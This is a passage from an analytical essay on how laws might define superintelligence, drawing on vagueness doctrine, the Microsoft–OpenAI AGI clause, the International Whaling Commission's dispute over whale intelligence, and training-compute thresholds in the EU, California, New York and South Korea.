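By their argument, a single cut-off for intelligence is worse than ordinary line-drawing. California's choice of 0.08 rather than 0.07 as the blood-alcohol limit for drivers was also somewhat arbitrary, but nobody disputed which of two drivers had more alcohol in the blood. With intelligence, two defensible scales can rank the same two models differently, and moving the cut-off on either scale does not settle which ranking to use.

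A ban that covers only systems better than people at everything might also never apply. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. An overwhelmingly capable system could then remain legal because it misjudges shadows in photographs. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work they extend, describes "savant" systems that are far above people in some respects and below them in others. She warns that anyone waiting for AI to become humanlike might be caught off guard.

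*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts the view that intelligence is one capacity, measurable in any system, with the view that it is a set of capacities that no common measure covers. Researchers who hold the first view interpret improvements in larger models as progress towards general intelligence, while those who hold the second interpret them as progress on particular tests. If intelligence is one capacity, sensible scales should mostly agree, and how they weight different abilities would matter less. A legislature does not need to settle this, because even if intelligence is many abilities, a laboratory can still measure whether a model finds software flaws, and a law could name that ability directly.

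### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried to make legal rights depend on AGI, with billions of dollars at stake. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Their agreement excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could license, and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI could therefore cut off much of Microsoft's access by deciding that its technology met this loosely worded definition.

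Leaked documents later revealed a financial test, which Fletcher and Khan describe as requiring ChatGPT to generate $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI. The amount is specific, but they ask how AGI would "generate" a profit and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value. Profit is also a poor proxy for capability, because a mediocre chatbot could pass with enough subscribers and a system that outperformed everyone would fail while it remained in the laboratory.

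OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and verification would have fewer consequences. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would also stop on verification. The announcement did not specify which definition of AGI the panel would apply.

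In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, still runs to 2032. A date works as a threshold for dividing money because neither party can dispute it, but it would not work for a ban on dangerous systems because it does not measure how dangerous a system is.

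Fletcher and Khan think a clause like this can reward delay, vagueness about what a model can do, or a shifting definition, even while the technology stays the same. A party can also have an incentive to claim that AGI has already been reached. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had achieved a form of AGI. A regulator should expect the same behaviour from companies whose products depend on whether a system meets the definition.

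### What courts and agencies can supply

Many laws work without a test in the statute. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned contracts "in restraint of trade", which describes nearly every contract, since any deal ties up someone's business. In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that the act reached only unreasonable restraints, and later cases made price-fixing illegal without inquiry into whether it was reasonable. When defendants in *Nash v. United States* (1913) argued that the act was too vague to support its criminal penalties, Justice Holmes replied that the law is "full of instances where a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

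Agencies can supply a missing test faster. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their products worked, and in 1970 the Food and Drug Administration specified what such a study needs. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could similarly publish a comparison group and a list of tasks. But since *Loper Bright* (2024), US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because the agency administers it. Congress would have to give the department the power to define superintelligence, but the Sanders-Casar bill sets the definition in the statute.

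The better objection to relying on courts is that they need time to settle what a term means. Judges worked out the meaning of "restraint of trade" over decades, through a long series of disputes in which a wrong answer cost money. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, so courts may see few disputes. If the sponsors of the bans are right about the danger, the first disputed case could also be the one that matters most, and it would be dangerous to leave the definition unsettled until then.

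Another reply is that the definition still settles the plain cases, which Hart called the core. All twelve readings would agree about a model that scored 100 in every row of the table. A clear core is usually enough for a law to work, but here the regulated firms' models are all in the penumbra, Hart's term for the doubtful cases. They may stay there for years before any model reaches the core, if one ever does.

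Defenders of vague wording also argue, with good reason, that precise rules show people exactly how to avoid them. If a statute listed the five kinds of work in the table and required superiority in all of them, a developer could escape it by leaving its model bad at reading everyday scenes. A vaguer word would give the regulator grounds to object. Legislators can combine a measurable threshold with a broader prohibition. The prohibitions in the Sanders-Casar summary extend to anyone who tries to "circumvent" them, and California kept "under the influence" after it adopted the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit. But people near the line then depend on someone's judgement again, and under the Sanders-Casar proposal they could go to prison over it.

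### Prison and fair notice

Under the US Constitution's void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts refuse to enforce a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that lets police and prosecutors enforce it as they please. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than "the current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid a range of wages, and nobody could say where a locality ended, so people had to "necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". The phrase "human cognitive performance" has much the same defect, because human performance also varies and the phrase does not specify a level.

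*Johnson v. United States* (2015) weakens the reply that a vague definition is workable if it has clear central cases. A federal law lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". After trying in four previous cases to find a workable meaning for this phrase, the Supreme Court gave up. It rejected the idea that a vague provision survives merely because some conduct plainly falls within it. The Court had no general objection to juries applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real events, but this law required judges to imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it would be.

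By that reasoning, the comparison with people is probably the safer part of the Sanders-Casar definition, since a jury would at least have a real model and real scores to examine. The precursor provisions look weaker. They concern traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a jury would have to imagine a future system and then judge whether the traits could lead to it. The listed traits also involve matters of degree. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, and the listed traits give no figure for it.

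Companies get less protection from vague laws than individuals do. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court was more tolerant of vague business regulation because firms can study a rule in advance and ask the regulator what it means. It added that requiring proof of knowing wrongdoing can make up for some vagueness. That may not help much here because, according to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one knows about. An engineer who knows that experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence arguably knows that a given model might qualify.

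A court could uphold the ban by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), when it limited a broad fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks. The ban might then cover only systems that outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything. That would give defendants fair notice, but the law would begin to apply only after someone had built what its sponsors wanted to prevent.

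### States without a common court

None of these repairs works well between governments. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction. If one of them read "human" as the median adult and the other as the median expert, each could in good faith accuse the other of cheating, and the Court could not decide between them unless both consented. Their readings would probably follow their interests, since a country with the leading laboratories gains from a narrow definition and a country trying to catch up gains from a broad one.

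The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains one term with a clear test and one without. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and governments have had no trouble applying that definition. It also forbids other members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not define the word, and how close a country may come to a working bomb has been in dispute, on and off, ever since. Inspectors can report how much uranium a plant has enriched, but the treaty's members still have to agree on whether that counts as manufacture.

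## The dispute over whale intelligence at the International Whaling Commission

Around 1980, several members of the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for whales, wanted it to consider how intelligent whales are. The Commission held a meeting on the subject, and two years later it voted to halt commercial whaling. The vote did not depend on how intelligent whales are, which the Commission never settled.

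The Commission works under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which governments signed in 1946 to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Members change catch limits by amending a schedule to the convention. Amendments need a three-quarters majority, and a government that objects within 90 days can avoid being bound by them. Article V says amendments "shall be based on scientific findings". The convention does not define scientific findings, but in practice the Commission turned to its Scientific Committee, whose members estimate how many whales each stock contains and how many can be killed without shrinking it. The whales' intelligence does not affect these estimates.

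### How intelligence reached the Commission

John Lilly, an American physician who experimented on captive dolphins in the 1950s and 1960s, did as much as anyone to spread the idea that whales and dolphins might rival people in intelligence. In *Man and Dolphin* (1961) he predicted that humans would be communicating with another species within a decade or two. By 1967 he was writing about the minds of sperm whales, which no laboratory had kept. The legal scholars D'Amato and Chopra (1991) rely heavily on him in *Whales*, and their footnotes include some of his odder claims. He estimated that a sperm whale would need about a sixth of its brain to think the way people do. He speculated that it could use the rest to replay any past experience like a film, with tastes and emotions, and then edit the film to plan what to do next time. He also believed that sperm whales leave people alone because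 they know about nuclear weapons, having swum near the Pacific test sites.

A human brain weighs roughly a sixth as much as a large sperm whale's, so the figure of a sixth assumes that a gram of whale brain does as much thinking as a gram of human brain, which nobody had shown. No evidence supported the claims about the film and the nuclear tests.

Similar language soon entered government policy in Australia, which still had a whaling station. In his *Electorate Talk* of 19 March 1978, Prime Minister Fraser called the whale "special and intelligent" while announcing who would lead an independent inquiry into whaling. The inquiry's terms of reference, in the government archive PM Transcripts, included "any special features of whales" that might bear on their conservation. Sir Sydney Frost, a retired chief justice of Papua New Guinea, ran the inquiry and reported in December 1978. Project Syndicate's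 *Hypocrisy on the High Seas* quotes him on "the real possibility" that whales have "a remarkably developed brain and a high degree of intelligence". This was a modest finding, and Frost's case did not rest on it alone, because he also thought the killing methods inhumane. His ten recommendations, as summarised in the Australian Government's *25 years of whale protection in Australia* (2004), do not mention intelligence.

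Fraser accepted all ten on 4 April 1979. In the record of the Australian House of Representatives (1979), he refers to "a species as special and intelligent as the whale" in a sentence about the threat of extinction. In a separate sentence, he says that many people find harpooning offensive and inconsistent with "the ideals of mankind". D'Amato and Chopra quote a different version, taken from a book about the anti-whaling campaign, in which people object to killing "these special and intelligent animals". This version merges the two sentences and makes intelligence look like the basis of the objection, whereas in the parliamentary record it is closer to a compliment.

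Fraser's compliment came after Australian whaling had ended, so nobody had to decide how intelligent a whale must be before Australians should stop killing it. An opposition member reminded the House that the whaling company at Albany had announced its closure in July 1978, after its British buyers stopped ordering sperm oil. The cut-off for whaling there was the end of 1978.

### The Washington meeting of 1980

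In 1978 the Commission endorsed a plan from its Scientific Committee to collect studies of whale behaviour "in relation to assessment and management" and to look for co-sponsors for a meeting. According to the agenda papers attached to Mercer (1979), in *Canadian Delegation Report 31st Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission*, almost no one except environmental groups offered practical support. The Commission nevertheless agreed in July 1979 to hold the meeting within a year.

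The meeting on cetacean behaviour, intelligence and the ethics of killing cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) took place in Washington from 28 April to 1 May 1980, chaired by Australia's commissioner, J. D. Ovington. Mercer's (1980) summary of the outcome for Canada's fisheries minister, in *Canadian Delegation Report 32nd Annual Meeting International Whaling Commission*, contains no definition of intelligence, no test for it and no ranking of species. It lists proposals for two workshops. The Scientific Committee would hold one on whatever mattered most to "the assessment and management of cetaceans", and the Technical Committee, where government delegates prepare the Commission's decisions, would hold the other to continue the discussion between philosophers and whaling officials.

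When the Commission met in Brighton that July, the Technical Committee forwarded only the proposal for a scientific workshop to the full session, which adopted it by consensus. Article V may be one reason, since a finding about behaviour could support a change in catch limits, but it is hard to see how a philosophical discussion could.

The scientific workshop met in Seattle in April 1982, and its proceedings came out in 1986 as *Behaviour of Whales in Relation to Management*. The title no longer included the word "intelligence". Knowledge of whale behaviour was useful to people who set quotas. Sperm whales, for example, live in groups of females that a few large males visit to mate, so killing the large males may reduce births by more than the number killed would suggest. Scientists could study this effect without deciding whether a complicated social life is a sign of intelligence.

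The ethical discussion took much longer to resume. The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Whale Welfare and Ethics Workshop* (2011) records a two-day meeting in Cornwall, whose conclusions cover killing whales, using them in research, watching them from boats, and injuring them with nets and ships.

### Ranking whales by their brains

Most of the argument outside the Commission was about whales' brains, partly because nobody could test a live sperm whale's intelligence, while scientists on factory ships could weigh the brains of whales that had been killed.

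Whales' ranking by brain size depends heavily on whether brain weight is measured on its own or as a share of body weight. In *Management by Totemization*, a critique of the anti-whaling campaign, the anthropologist Kalland (1993) accepts that the sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal. But that brain makes up only 0.021% of the whale's body weight, compared with 0.08% for a cow, 0.15% for an elephant and 2.1% for a human.

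Share of body weight is a poor measure too, because it favours small animals. A mouse of 20 grams with a brain of 0.4 grams scores 2%, about the same as a person. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison popularised a correction, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain an average mammal of its size would have:

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

Here E is brain weight and P is body weight, both in grams. An EQ of 1 means the brain is of average weight for the animal's size. For a sperm whale of 37 tonnes, the formula predicts a brain of about 13.3 kilograms. Its actual brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, so its EQ is 0.59. The table applies the same calculation to six animals, using typical weights that were chosen to agree with Kalland's percentages where he gives them.

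| Animal | Brain weight | Share of body weight | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale | 7.8 kg | 0.021% | 0.59 |
| Asian elephant | 4.5 kg | 0.15% | 1.8 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1.8 kg | 0.86% | 4.2 |
| Human | 1.35 kg | 2.1% | 7.0 |
| Cow | 0.44 kg | 0.08% | 0.55 |
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 2% | 0.45 |

Among the species compared, the sperm whale ranks first by brain weight, last by brain weight as a share of body weight, and fourth by encephalization quotient (EQ), where it is practically level with the cow. The bottlenose dolphin scores well on EQ, which helps explain why campaigners moved so easily between talking about dolphins and whales.

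EQ has its own problems, and they are worst for whales. Some biologists fitted the curve to larger samples of mammals and got an exponent nearer 3/4 than 2/3, which moves the cow's EQ from below the sperm whale's to about a third above it. Blubber adds weight that needs little nervous control. If it makes up a third of the whale's weight, leaving it out raises the whale's EQ from 0.59 to 0.77. Female sperm whales weigh perhaps a third as much as males but have brains only somewhat lighter. A female of 15 tonnes with a 6.5-kilogram brain has an EQ of about 0.9, roughly 50% higher than the male's, but it would be odd to conclude that she is 50% more intelligent.

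It is also unclear whether EQ tracks intelligence. In 2007 the biologist Robert Deaner and his colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted the results of many laboratory tests on monkeys and apes better than EQ did. This favours the measure on which the sperm whale ranks first, but it can't show that the relationship holds for an animal as different from monkeys and apes as a 37-tonne whale that hunts by echo.

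### What the scientists and lawyers disagreed about

Kalland complains more broadly that campaigners had invented a "super-whale". People who talk about "the whale" give one imaginary animal traits that belong to different species. The sperm whale has the largest brain, the bottlenose dolphin has the high ratio of brain to body, the humpback sings, the gray whale is friendly, and the blue and the bowhead are at risk of extinction. He adds that honey bees also communicate elaborately and bats also navigate by echo, so neither ability proves high intelligence. He cites Margaret Klinowska, an adviser to the World Conservation Union, whose view is that a dolphin's brain is closer in structure to a hedgehog's or a bat's than to a primate's.

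Kalland had a stake in the question, and his article ends with the harm the whaling ban did to fishing communities in northern Norway. But he is plainly right about Lilly, and about D'Amato and Chopra, whom he criticises for relying on Lilly and ignoring scientists who disagreed. Klinowska's point about structure has held up less well. In 2007 Patrick Hof and Estel Van der Gucht reported that humpback whales have a type of large spindle-shaped neuron that anatomists had associated with humans and great apes. This seemed to support the case for whale intelligence, but other researchers then found the same cells in cows and pigs.

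The neuroscientist Paul Manger went further than Klinowska in *An Examination of Cetacean Brain Structure* (2006). He noted that whale and dolphin brains have a high proportion of glia, the cells that support neurons, and proposed that these brains grew large to generate heat as the oceans cooled around 30 million years ago. On his account, whales have no neural basis for high intelligence. Lori Marino and many co-authors replied the next year in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*. They disputed that his theory fit the fossil record and cited evidence from behaviour. Dolphins had learned to follow instructions in artificial languages whose meaning depended on word order, some wild dolphins carry sponges on their snouts as tools, and two captive dolphins had used mirrors to inspect marks that researchers drew on their bodies. Manger later answered that such observations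 were weaker than people thought and that other animals do similar things.

Manger judged cetacean intelligence by what the brain tissue could support, while Marino and her colleagues judged it by what the animals did. Most of the behavioural evidence came from bottlenose dolphins, which commercial whalers did not hunt, so even if the Commission had fully accepted Marino's argument, it would have learned little about minke or fin whales.

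The question mattered to D'Amato and Chopra because they wanted to show that whales have, or are about to have, a legal right to life. Customary international law forms when governments consistently act in a certain way and come to believe that the law requires it. D'Amato and Chopra trace six stages in how governments have treated whales: free resource, regulation, conservation, protection, preservation and "entitlement", a right that belongs to the whales themselves. Entitlement is the hardest stage to establish, since a government that stops whaling because stocks are low has not accepted that whales have a right to live, and may want to start again when stocks recover.

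Their moral argument depends less on intelligence than its opening pages suggest. They quote Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, and an unintelligent animal can suffer. They then bring intelligence back by arguing that whales, whose minds may be superior to ours, may suffer to a degree we cannot fathom. Both claims are speculative. Without them, the case rests on whales' capacity for pain and on their having communities. That case would still be serious, but its focus on whales rather than cows would be harder to explain. They concede that whales need not be the only animals with such a claim.

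### The ground for the 1982 moratorium

In July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The text it added to the schedule commits the Commission to keep the ban under review on "the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider new limits. The text does not mention intelligence or ethics.

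The proposals that led up to it fit that reading. The papers for the 1979 meeting show that the United States justified its proposed ban on commercial whaling by "serious flaws in design and practice" in the existing quota system. The Seychelles wanted to halt sperm whaling because the Scientific Committee could no longer supply reliable numbers, and asked that the halt last "at least until there is a sound scientific basis for its safe continuation". Britain's government told the House of Commons in 1979 that it would press for further studies during a moratorium. The 1979 meeting banned factory ships, which process whales at sea, but exempted the hunting of minke whales. The Scientific Committee thought the southern minke stock was growing, so a concern about numbers would explain this exemption better than a concern about the whales' minds.

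The scientific case for a moratorium was disputed. D'Amato and Chopra report that in 1972 the Scientific Committee said a blanket moratorium "cannot be justified scientifically", since some stocks were healthy. Canada gave much the same reason for voting against the bans proposed in 1980. The ban on all commercial whaling got 13 votes to 9, well short of the required three-quarters. A three-year ban on sperm whaling got 14 to 6, and the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, blamed Canada in its *Information Report* (1980) for the proposal's defeat by one vote. By 1982 Canada had left the Commission and many governments without whaling fleets had joined. These changes probably did more to produce a majority than any new discovery about whales.

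Governments may vote for one reason and record another, and the evidence that many did so is what happened when the numbers improved. Kalland reports that the US commissioner, John Knauss, said in 1991 that he would now have to oppose whaling on ethical grounds, because the science indicated that whalers could safely hunt some stocks. In the same year the World Wide Fund for Nature said doubt was growing about killing whales for profit, even if it were sustainable and humane. The Commission's scientists produced a cautious new method for setting quotas in the early 1990s, and the Commission has never used it to allow commercial whaling. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium in time, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

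The Commission had a measurable test for the ban, but the test did not measure what many of its members cared about. This caused little visible conflict while stocks were low. Once some stocks recovered, whaling countries could accuse opponents of breaking a promise, and opponents could not cite anything in the convention that made a whale's mind relevant. Governments still argue from whale intelligence. *Welfare cetaceans and ethical questions*, a page from Belgium's health ministry, FPS Public Health, credits some species with intelligence and self-awareness comparable to those of apes and elephants.

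### Whether a narwhal is a whale

The Commission also quarrelled over the word "whale", which looks much easier to define than "intelligence". The 1946 convention does not define it. In 1979 the Scientific Committee recommended that the convention's schedule list the narwhal and the beluga, or white whale, as whales, so that the Commission could manage hunting by indigenous communities in the Arctic. The committee also wanted full protection for the belugas of Cumberland Sound, off Baffin Island.

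Mercer, Canada's commissioner, told the meeting that small cetaceans lay outside the convention and that the coastal state should manage them. Brazil, Denmark, Chile and the Soviet Union agreed. The United States thought both species were within the Commission's jurisdiction. Britain observed that nobody had ever clearly defined that jurisdiction, and proposed waiting a year while governments took legal advice.

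Biologists could not have resolved this, because everyone at the table knew what a narwhal was and the dispute was about who had the power to regulate it. In 1980 Canada itself drafted an amendment that extended the factory-ship ban to killer whales, which belong to the dolphin family, and the Commission adopted it without a vote. Canada had less reason to be strict about the word "whale" when the hunting was far from its own coast.

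The compromise on narwhals and belugas did not change the definition. Under a joint Canadian and American resolution, passed in 1980 by 15 votes to 6, the Scientific Committee would continue studying small cetaceans and the secretariat would send its advice directly to the governments concerned. Canada kept its authority, and the other members still had access to the information. The resolution did not limit beluga catches. Governments that cannot agree on which AI systems count as superintelligent could similarly exchange test results in the meantime, though this would not stop anyone from building such systems.

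### What carries over to AI

Campaigners cited the intelligence of whales as a reason to protect them, whereas the superintelligence bills treat intelligence as a reason to forbid a system. This changes who gains from exaggerating. Whaling companies stood to gain from low estimates of whale intelligence, and conservation groups, whose donors liked whales, from high ones. An AI company can gain from a high estimate when it is raising money and from a low one when a regulator asks whether its model falls under a ban.

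Mistakes also have different consequences in whaling and AI law. If the Commission protected an animal that turned out to be no more intelligent than a cow, whalers and their towns lost income, and members could lift the ban later. If a law wrongly classed a dangerous model as harmless, lawmakers might not get a chance to correct it. The nearest equivalent in whaling is the extinction of a species, and the Commission could act on that risk by using whale counts, without knowing anything about the animals' minds.

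Kalland's super-whale has a partial counterpart in AI. A legislator who has read that one system breaks into networks, another designs proteins and a third persuades voters may end up describing a single machine with all three abilities, which nobody has built. A whale cannot acquire the traits of other species, but a developer can train one model to do all three things or connect several models that each do one, so the legislator's description may fit a system that someone might build next year.

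The largest difference between whales and AI systems is that people can test AI systems almost at will. A laboratory can give a model ten thousand tasks, erase its memory of them, take away its tools and repeat the tasks on an identical copy. Nobody will ever do that with a sperm whale. Lilly could write as he did about sperm whales because no experiment was likely to contradict him, whereas a company's similar claims about a model could be tested quickly. Yet researchers did test dolphins, and Manger and Marino still disagreed about what the results meant. With more testing, a court would learn what a model can do on each task, but the judge would still have to know which tasks the law covers.

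Training compute, the count of operations on which several of the bills rely, is current AI law's closest equivalent to the brain measures. It is a measure of size that an official can check without observing the model's behavior, and it is much easier to record accurately than the weight of a whale. But relying on it assumes that one operation is as good as another, much as Lilly assumed that one gram of brain is as good as another, and the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling.

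## Training compute as a legal threshold

The European Union, South Korea and California now use training compute to determine which AI developers owe special legal duties, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Legislators mostly knew that compute was a rough measure of ability, but they wanted a number that developers could calculate before training, when a model's ability cannot yet be tested.

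Training compute is related to capability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model gets steadily better at predicting text as its size, training data and training compute grow. Better prediction isn't enough to forecast which abilities a model will gain, but for several years the models trained with the most compute were also, broadly, the most capable.

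Large training runs are also hard to hide. H100 chips often run at about half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations, and they would draw roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. But regulators still mostly rely on what developers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such declarations, including those about compute.

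### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for some dense language models, meaning those that use every parameter on every token, built on the transformer design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. The backward step, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. The formula would overstate the compute of mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent large models, because they use only some of their parameters on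 each token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta published the same figure. The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 used in the other laws.

Ranking models by parameter count alone would give a different order from ranking them by training compute. One of the Commission's anonymous examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, while another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

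Developers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. The guidelines accept any method that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25. This error is small compared with the others that come from using compute to measure capability, but it matters to a company planning a run close to the threshold.

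### The two lines in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", but doesn't list the tasks. The European Commission decided that a precise list was not feasible. It instead adopted an indicative criterion that a model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from academics and non-profit researchers, and it did not think the Act was aimed at them.

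The definition overrides either part of the criterion when they conflict. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it does only transcription well, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 is general-purpose if it can do many different things. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models in a second tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have much heavier duties, including model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A model is in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The test is relative, and the Commission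 does not read it as a fixed level of ability, so a model that qualified in 2024 might no longer match the most advanced models by 2026.

Article 51 of the Act adds a fixed threshold to that changing definition, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Companies allocate their chips before a training run begins, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total then. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has met or will meet the threshold, so the duty can arise before training starts.

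The provider can contest the presumption in its notification by arguing that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof and can cite benchmark results, including forecasts for an unfinished model. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safety measures, since a model that needs them is still risky. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Because the provider can contest it, the presumption is more like the one California adopted for drunk drivers in 1969 than the later offence of driving above a fixed blood-alcohol limit.

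The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes measuring the number of people who directly interact with a model, because some harms, such as widespread bias, depend more on use than on ability. The EU has also commissioned a capability score. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months.

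### Pressure to raise the EU's number

The Commission may change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare local firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety rules, also supported a revision. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, called 10^25 too blunt and asked for 10^26.

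In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, the EU's main package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July without changing the threshold, and the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gave it as 10^25 in late November. By then the threshold had real consequences, because the Commission had been able to fine model providers since 2 August, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

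### California, New York and South Korea

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

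California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations stops developers from avoiding the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers of frontier models must publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

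New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two numbers. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

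South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. Under the decree, a system that reaches the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said no existing model met all the conditions.

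| Law | Line, in operations | Further condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23, indicative | Generates language, or images or video from text | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, rebuttable | None | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Advanced technology and serious potential effects | 22 January 2026 |
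| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027 |

The American laws have no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation. A frontier developer in California cannot avoid the law by arguing that its large model is harmless, and the state cannot extend the law to a small model that turns out to be dangerous. The California legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". Only the legislature can change the compute threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend annually, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

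### How many models are over each line

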